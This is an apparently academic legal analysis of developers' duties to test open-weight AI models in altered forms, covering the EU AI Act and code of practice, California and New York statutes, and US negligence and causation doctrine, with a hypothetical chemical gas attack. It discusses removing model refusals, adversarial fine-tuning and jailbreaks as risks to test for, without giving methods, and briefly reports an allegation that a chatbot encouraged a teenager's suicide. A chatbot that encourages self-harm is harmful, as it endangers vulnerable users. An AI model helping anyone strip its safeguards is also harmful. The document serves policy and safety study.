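The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but they must still carry out these evaluations if their models pose systemic risk.

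The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can comply. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission. Under its appendix on model evaluations, testers should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario could. Suggested methods include fine-tuning, scaffolding and added tools. Testers should also match the way people are expected to use the model, including its tools. Evaluation teams should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists.

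Under the code, safeguards should also be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, given how the provider releases the model. The provider of a hosted model might meet this standard by controlling who can fine-tune it. The provider of an open-weight model has no such control, so it has to show that the model is acceptably safe with its refusals removed, which is difficult without testing it in that condition.

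Signing the code is voluntary. The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it complies.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any fine would be for breaching the Act, not the code, but a signatory that ignored the code's testing provisions would lose the simplest way to show that it had complied with the Act.

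The power to evaluate is especially useful for open weights, because the Commission's experts could download a model, remove its refusals and compare their results with the provider's, but the power to recall is much less useful once copies have spread. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days later, but the model's training probably used fewer than 10^25 operations, so the law doesn't presume that it carries systemic risk.

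Tse and colleagues explain that, under EU guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. California's SB 1047 had a similar limit for fine-tuning, at three-tenths of its threshold for a covered model. Under either rule, a person who uses little computing power to remove a model's refusals does not take over the original developer's duties.

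### Official guidance and federal review in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST appears not to have issued a final version. AI 800-1 advises developers to anticipate how malicious actors could misuse a model and to measure that risk before release, taking into account techniques those actors could use to get more out of the model or bypass its safeguards. It also warns that once weights are widely available, a developer has very few ways to withdraw them or prevent changes to them. The second draft gives more attention to marginal risk and open models than the first.

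A claimant could use the drafts to show that the US government had drawn attention to the problem by mid-2024. They are weaker evidence of exactly what a developer should have tested, because drafts are open to comment and may change.

The federal government's voluntary safety review offers even less guidance on open-weight models because it apparently excludes them. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign that the chipmaker Nvidia and a trade group for small technology companies began in response to talk of restricting Chinese models. If he is right, the exclusion reflects concern for competition and innovation rather than a finding that open-weight models are safe, which would weaken a developer's argument that the government saw no need to review them.

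A reviewer can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it. Some opponents of reviewing open models argue that review would be pointless because attackers can remove the safeguards a reviewer approves, but this objection is strong only against a review limited to the released checkpoint. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to it, that people can also get round the safeguards on closed models, for instance by training another model on a closed model's answers.

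Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to test open-weight models in the forms attackers would produce. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would make developers of the largest models take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them.

### Advice from Britain and from developers

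*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in August 2025, calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". The techniques it rates as most important include filtering the training data, which reduces risk, and audits with full access to the model, which measure it. The advice is not binding, and the institute describes its ratings of techniques as its researchers' best guesses. It also doesn't specify how much computing power or expertise testers should assume an attacker has.

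Tse and colleagues go further in the framework they published in November 2026. They regard worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. They also want developers to consider other alterations, including merging the model with others, compressing it, and training a new model on its answers.

The framework sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. A developer should publish the weights without restriction only in the green zone, where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and likely altered versions, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. A developer that has tested only the released checkpoint can't tell which zone its model belongs in.

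The framework is voluntary and covers only models near the frontier, but Z.ai helped write it, which makes it hard to dismiss as a closed-model company's attempt to burden its competitors. China's standards committee has asked for less. Its guidance, as Tse and colleagues describe it, calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

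### Negligence per se

A statute can affect a negligence case even if it doesn't give victims a right to sue. One night in 1915, a car hit a buggy near Tarrytown, New York, carrying a couple named Martin, and killed the husband. The buggy had no lights, though state law required them. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that breaking such a law without an excuse is negligence in itself, not merely evidence of it. The violation therefore counted against the Martins.

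Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a statute can itself establish negligence. Section 14 of the American Law Institute's 2010 Restatement requires that the statute be designed to prevent the kind of accident that happened and that the victim belong to the group it was meant to protect. States vary in how much weight they give a violation. California presumes that the violator was negligent but lets the defendant rebut this by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. In New York, violating a state statute can be negligence per se, but violating an agency's regulation is only some evidence of negligence. So if New York's new AI office required developers to test altered versions of their models, a developer that ignored the rule would not automatically be negligent.

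The doctrine gives little help today to someone harmed by an altered model. SB 53 doesn't require the test, so a developer that skips it doesn't violate the statute. Most of the statute's duties concern publication, and a claimant would struggle to show that a missing document led to an attack. The statute also targets catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, so it probably wasn't meant to protect the victim of an ordinary scam.

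A company that broke a promise in its own framework would be easier to sue. Suppose its framework commits it to testing a version of its model without refusals, it skips the test, and someone uses such a version in an attack that kills a hundred people. The company has violated SB 53, a law meant to reduce that kind of risk. A court might still hesitate to apply negligence per se, because the company wrote the standard itself and a rival that promised nothing would not be held to it. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's amended act expressly creates no private right to sue. Developers would cite these provisions as signs that lawmakers did not want private lawsuits to enforce the rules.

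Even SB 1047 would have given courts little guidance by requiring "reasonable care", because courts already have to decide what reasonable care requires in ordinary negligence cases. The bill's more specific duties, such as describing how tests dealt with post-training modifications, would have been easier for a claimant to use.

Some European countries have a similar rule. In Germany, for example, a person who culpably breaks a law intended to protect others must pay for the resulting damage. No court appears to have decided whether the AI Act's testing duties count as such a law.

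### Codes and guidance as evidence

Judges often let juries consider published safety standards, including codes and guidance, when deciding what a careful company would have done, usually with an expert to explain them. A standard can show that people in the field knew about a danger and considered a precaution practical, but like industry custom, it is not conclusive.

A document's weight depends partly on its date. The British advice came out more than three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, so it is weak evidence of what developers should have known at the time of that release. It is much stronger evidence against a company that published a highly capable model in late 2026. The November 2026 framework is too recent to use against most existing releases.

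A document also carries more weight against a company that wrote or accepted it. If Z.ai published a future frontier model without testing altered versions, a claimant could ask why it had called such testing necessary. A company that signed the EU code would face a similar question, even in an American court. A company with no connection to either document could reply that they reflect other people's ambitions or a foreign legal system. That reply weakens as more bodies independently give the same advice.

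A developer that followed the EU code's testing provisions would also have good evidence of care, even if its model later contributed to harm. Compliance with SB 53 is less persuasive because the law does not prescribe any particular test. Neither SB 53 nor New York's act replaces negligence law, since both preserve duties under other laws (New York's provision is reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*). New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. In a case about an altered model, that would usually be the person who altered it.

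### What each instrument requires

The table compares the instruments' treatment of the three kinds of altered version.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Refusals removed | Trained in dangerous skills | Tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Testing procedure had to cover it | Testing procedure had to cover it | Testing procedure had to cover it |
| California SB 53 | Binding and in force | Not mentioned, but arguably part of the risk assessment | Same | Same, unless the model did not materially contribute to the harm |
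| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law, enforceable since August 2026 | Safeguards should withstand fine-tuning, and testers should have the version with the fewest safeguards | Testers should match relevant attackers | Testers should match expected tools |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | Allow for ways round safeguards | Allow for attackers' techniques | Allow for attackers' techniques |
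| UK AI Security Institute | Advice | Worst-case fine-tuning test is "crucial" | Same | Not specified |
| Framework by Tse and colleagues | Voluntary | Worst-case fine-tuning test is necessary | Same | Retest after a material change in tool use |
| US federal safety review | Voluntary | Apparently excludes open weights | Same | Same |

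## Whether a skipped test can be shown to have caused harm

A developer that skips a test it should have run is liable for a victim's injury only if the omission led to it. The claimant has to prove three things: the test would have revealed the danger, a reasonable developer would then have acted differently, and acting differently would have prevented the injury. The underlying rule, as Ramakrishnan explains, is that the careless part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm. Some scholars call this tortious-aspect causation. Publishing the weights may well have caused the harm, but the claimant still has to connect the harm to the skipped test.

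The whole sequence must be more likely than not, which is harder to prove than any one step. If there are three steps and each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before, the sequence is about 34 per cent likely. Each step would have to be about 80 per cent likely for the sequence to be more likely than not. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but a defence lawyer can make the same point without numbers.

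### Failure to test as a claim of its own

American courts have mostly refused to treat failure to test as a separate ground for liability. Bexis's list of these decisions has grown to 151, including a federal appeals ruling of September 2025 about an electroconvulsive therapy device. The list leaves out decisions that went the other way. In 1973, for example, a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law found enough evidence for a jury to decide that a drug maker had tested inadequately. Pennsylvania's own courts have since declined to follow that ruling.

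The reasoning is clearest in the California Court of Appeal's *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1999). Mildred Valentine received silicone breast implants in 1975, was diagnosed with lupus around 1976, and later sued with her husband. The first jury rejected their strict liability claim over the warnings. A second jury found no carelessness in design or manufacture. Nine of its twelve members thought the defendants had been careless in testing or inspection, but only eight of the required nine thought this had caused harm.

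The trial judge entered judgment for the defence, and the appeal court agreed. A maker tests a product so that it can correct dangers or warn about them. If the design, manufacture and warnings were all acceptable, the missing test cannot have hurt anyone. Valentine's husband argued that long-term tests would have revealed dangers unknown to the science of the time. The court refused to base liability on the results of tests that nobody had run.

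The Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of the resulting lung disease before trial. The manufacturers objected that the trial judge had implied an independent duty to test. Judge Wisdom replied that the duty was well established, and that the amount of research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved". None of the manufacturers had tested how its products affected insulation workers.

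But the $79,436 verdict that the court upheld rested on strict liability for failing to warn. The manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger, which medical journals had described since the 1930s, and Judge Wisdom used the missing tests to reject that argument. The failure to warn connected their conduct to the injury, because the jury's verdict implied that Borel would have avoided the danger if they had told him about it.

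The two decisions are therefore compatible. Under *Borel* a maker must test, and under *Valentine* a victim can recover for a failure to test only if that failure led to a defective product or an inadequate warning. In later cases on Bexis's list, the Fifth Circuit itself treated failure to test as part of a failure-to-warn claim.

Missing tests can still be useful evidence. Massachusetts' highest court, in another decision on the list, called them relevant to claims about design, manufacture or warnings. A claimant suing an AI developer would therefore do better to allege that releasing the weights was careless, and to use the missing test as evidence. Since a warning would rarely stop an attacker, the claimant has to argue that the developer should have made the model safer or kept the weights private.

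### A gas attack, step by step

Suppose a developer publishes a capable open-weight model in late 2026. It tested only the released checkpoint, which refused nearly every question about chemical weapons. Within days, someone posts a version with the refusals removed. A man uses it to plan a gas attack on an office building, and an injured worker sues the developer. Another open model of similar general ability, also without refusals, was already available. Assume the court agrees that the developer should have tested a version of its model without refusals.

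The worker first has to show which model the attacker used. This is easy if the police find the altered model and saved conversations on the attacker's laptop. If he destroyed the laptop, the claim would probably fail at this step. Ramakrishnan notes that a hosted service can log how people use a model, whereas a victim often can't trace an attack to particular open weights. A developer that cared only about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to release open weights, even though that is riskier.

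The office worker's claim is strongest on whether the test would have revealed the danger. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985), a woman blamed a contraceptive pill for a precancerous condition, but neither of her experts could say that the pill had probably caused it. The California Court of Appeal would not presume that the studies she said the company should have done would have proved the link. The office worker doesn't need that presumption, because the weights still exist and an expert can remove the refusals and run the missing test on the same file.

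The expert would have to use methods available at the time of release, because newer scaffolding might bring out more ability than the developer could have found. The result would also have to be clear enough to alarm a reasonable tester. Results can be mixed, as when OpenAI's altered gpt-oss beat human experts on one biology test and fell short of them on others.

Causation also depends on whether a reasonable developer would have acted differently after seeing an alarming test result. It could have kept the weights private, or removed material on chemical weapons from the training data and retrained the model. The developer should not escape liability by saying it would have ignored the result, if ignoring it would also have been careless. Its better argument is that publishing would have been reasonable anyway, because the other model was already available. OpenAI relied partly on similar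 reasoning when it released gpt-oss.

The claim is weakest on whether withholding the model would have prevented the injury. If the attacker would have downloaded the other model and carried out the same attack, withholding this one would have made no difference. Brown lost his case over the gas heater for a similar reason. The worker could reply that the attacker used this model, and that the developer should not benefit just because another model might have assisted the crime. But under the ordinary test of factual cause, a court considers what would have happened without the defendant's carelessness, so it can hardly ignore the other model.

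The worker could also question whether the other model was a real substitute, since it might have been weaker in chemistry or needed hardware the attacker did not have.

The table changes the facts one at a time, except in the last row. The percentages are invented, and each assumes the previous step has been proved.

| Facts | Test reveals danger | Developer acts differently | Injury prevented | Whole sequence |
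|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 90% | 40% | 30% | 11% |
| No similar open model existed | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Attacker had tried the other model and failed | 90% | 40% | 90% | 32% |
| Developer's own policy ruled out releasing such a model | 90% | 90% | 30% | 24% |
| Someone had trained the altered version in chemistry | 30% | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| Attacker had failed with the other model, and the policy ruled out release | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

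Removing the similar model is the only change that would, by itself, raise the probability of the whole sequence above 50 per cent, because it makes two steps more likely. If the attacker had already failed with the other model, it was clearly no substitute for him, but the developer could still argue that release had looked reasonable beforehand. A policy against release would rebut that argument but wouldn't show that the attacker needed this model, so the worker would probably need both the failed attempt and the policy.

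The first step is weaker if the attacker gave the model extra training in chemistry. A test that only removed the model's refusals might have found little, because the model learned the dangerous skill later, from that training. The worker would then have to persuade the court that reasonable care also required the far more expensive test that includes such training.

### The incentive not to test

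A developer thinking only of future lawsuits might prefer not to know what an altered version of its model can do, because test records can help a claimant prove both causation and the developer's knowledge of the danger. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive may be especially strong in AI, because makers of other dangerous products often have regulators who push them to test and disclose.

Test records are most damaging to a developer that finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway. If it withholds the model, nobody can sue over harm from the release, and if the results are reassuring, the records help its defence. Too little testing can also become evidence against a company. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Ramakrishnan reports that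 OpenAI defended itself by saying it had tested the model thoroughly before release.

However, many test records contain evidence both for and against the developer. OpenAI adopted only half of its outside reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss, and a claimant could read the rest to a jury. A developer that consulted nobody would not have created that evidence.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues are more optimistic in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). They cite nuclear security research, involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But nuclear operators already have to keep extensive safety records, so the research is better evidence for the benefit of good records over poor ones than for the claim that a developer is legally safer with records than without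 them.

### Removing the advantage of ignorance

Courts can reduce the advantage by treating a company as if it knew what reasonable inquiry would have shown, which is called constructive knowledge. Comment m of the product-liability Restatement applies this rule to sellers, and *Borel* held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert.

In *Valentine*, however, the court limited this knowledge to the best prevailing science. A developer could argue that no published science described what its new model could do, but this argument is weaker than the implant makers' was. In 1975 there were no reports of implants causing disease throughout the body, and a long-term study would have taken years. By late 2026, published tests had shown that refusals can hide dangerous knowledge, and a developer could remove the refusals from its own model in days.

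A second limit is that constructive knowledge does not prove the later steps of causation. It also does not normally justify punitive damages, although deliberate ignorance sometimes can. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson Products, Inc.* (1985), a California Court of Appeal case, a woman developed toxic shock syndrome while using a tampon. According to a later California opinion excerpted by Alexi, the company had received continuing complaints of vaginal infections but had tested the product inadequately. Because proper tests would have revealed the association, a jury could consider punitive damages.

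A developer would be in a similar position if it knew criminals were using altered copies of its last model and still did not test the next one. A general government warning about open weights would be weaker evidence, because it would not be about that developer's product.

Mandatory testing would stop developers from choosing to remain ignorant. Ramakrishnan favours giving government bodies or neutral experts the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly. If the rules also stated which results barred release, they would help claimants with the second step. But testing could become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

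Breaking a testing rule does not prove causation either. The claimant in *Jones* argued that the drug company had violated federal rules on clinical studies. The court said that even if the company had, she still had to prove that the pill caused her condition.

The law could also protect developers that test, for example by capping their liability or barring claimants from using test results to seek punitive damages. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident, could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety standards. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, worries that juries without technical expertise will judge developers years after the event. It wants experts to keep the standards current and developers to have clear, affordable ways to meet them in advance.

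Broad protection from liability for developers that test their models would cover a developer that discovered a grave danger and published the model anyway, and a cap on damages could leave victims without full compensation. Developers might choose easy tests just to qualify. Lawmakers could limit the protection to developers that used a recognised test of altered versions of the model, reported the full result and responded reasonably. But a court would then have to decide what response was reasonable, so developers would gain less certainty.

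Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, would use strict liability instead, partly because it is so hard to prove what a missing test would have changed. The office worker would no longer need to prove the first two steps, but the developer could still argue that the attacker would have used the other model. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make evidence of harm even more costly to a company, giving the company more reason not to look for it.

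### Shifting the burden of proof

A court could also require the developer to prove that skipping the test made no difference. California's leading example is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned without witnesses in a motel pool that lacked the lifeguard the law required. The state's Supreme Court put the burden on the motel to prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them. The court in *Jones* explained that the burden shifts when the defendant's carelessness was probably a cause and also made conclusive proof practically impossible.

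The gas attack fits this rule poorly. The developer did not destroy the evidence of what its model could do, because the worker's expert can still test the weights. A similar model was also available, so it is doubtful that skipping the test made any difference. The argument for shifting the burden is better on the second step, because the developer has most of the evidence about its decision. A court could reasonably require the developer to show that it would have published after a bad result, and that doing so would have been careful.

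Ramakrishnan argues that courts often relax the proof of causation when carelessness is clear, even without formally shifting the burden. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court awarded full damages. A jury angered by a developer's conduct might be just as generous to the office worker. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker had another model to use, while the crewman had no other source of rescue.

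If nobody can identify the model, the worker might rely on *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women sued over cancer they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage, and alleged that its makers had failed to test it. They could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The California Supreme Court allowed a claim against makers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company then had to prove that it could not have made the drug that caused the injury, as the California Court of Appeal described the rule in *Miles Laboratories, Inc. v. Superior Court (Fisher)* (1982).

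Market-share liability would be hard to apply to open-weight models. The DES makers sold essentially the same drug, whereas models differ in what they can do. Download counts are a poor measure of which models attackers use, and some developers may have tested their models properly. California's Supreme Court has also been cautious about extending exceptions to the usual rules for proving causation. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), it declined to shift the burden of proof in asbestos cases because it thought the ordinary jury instructions on causation were adequate.
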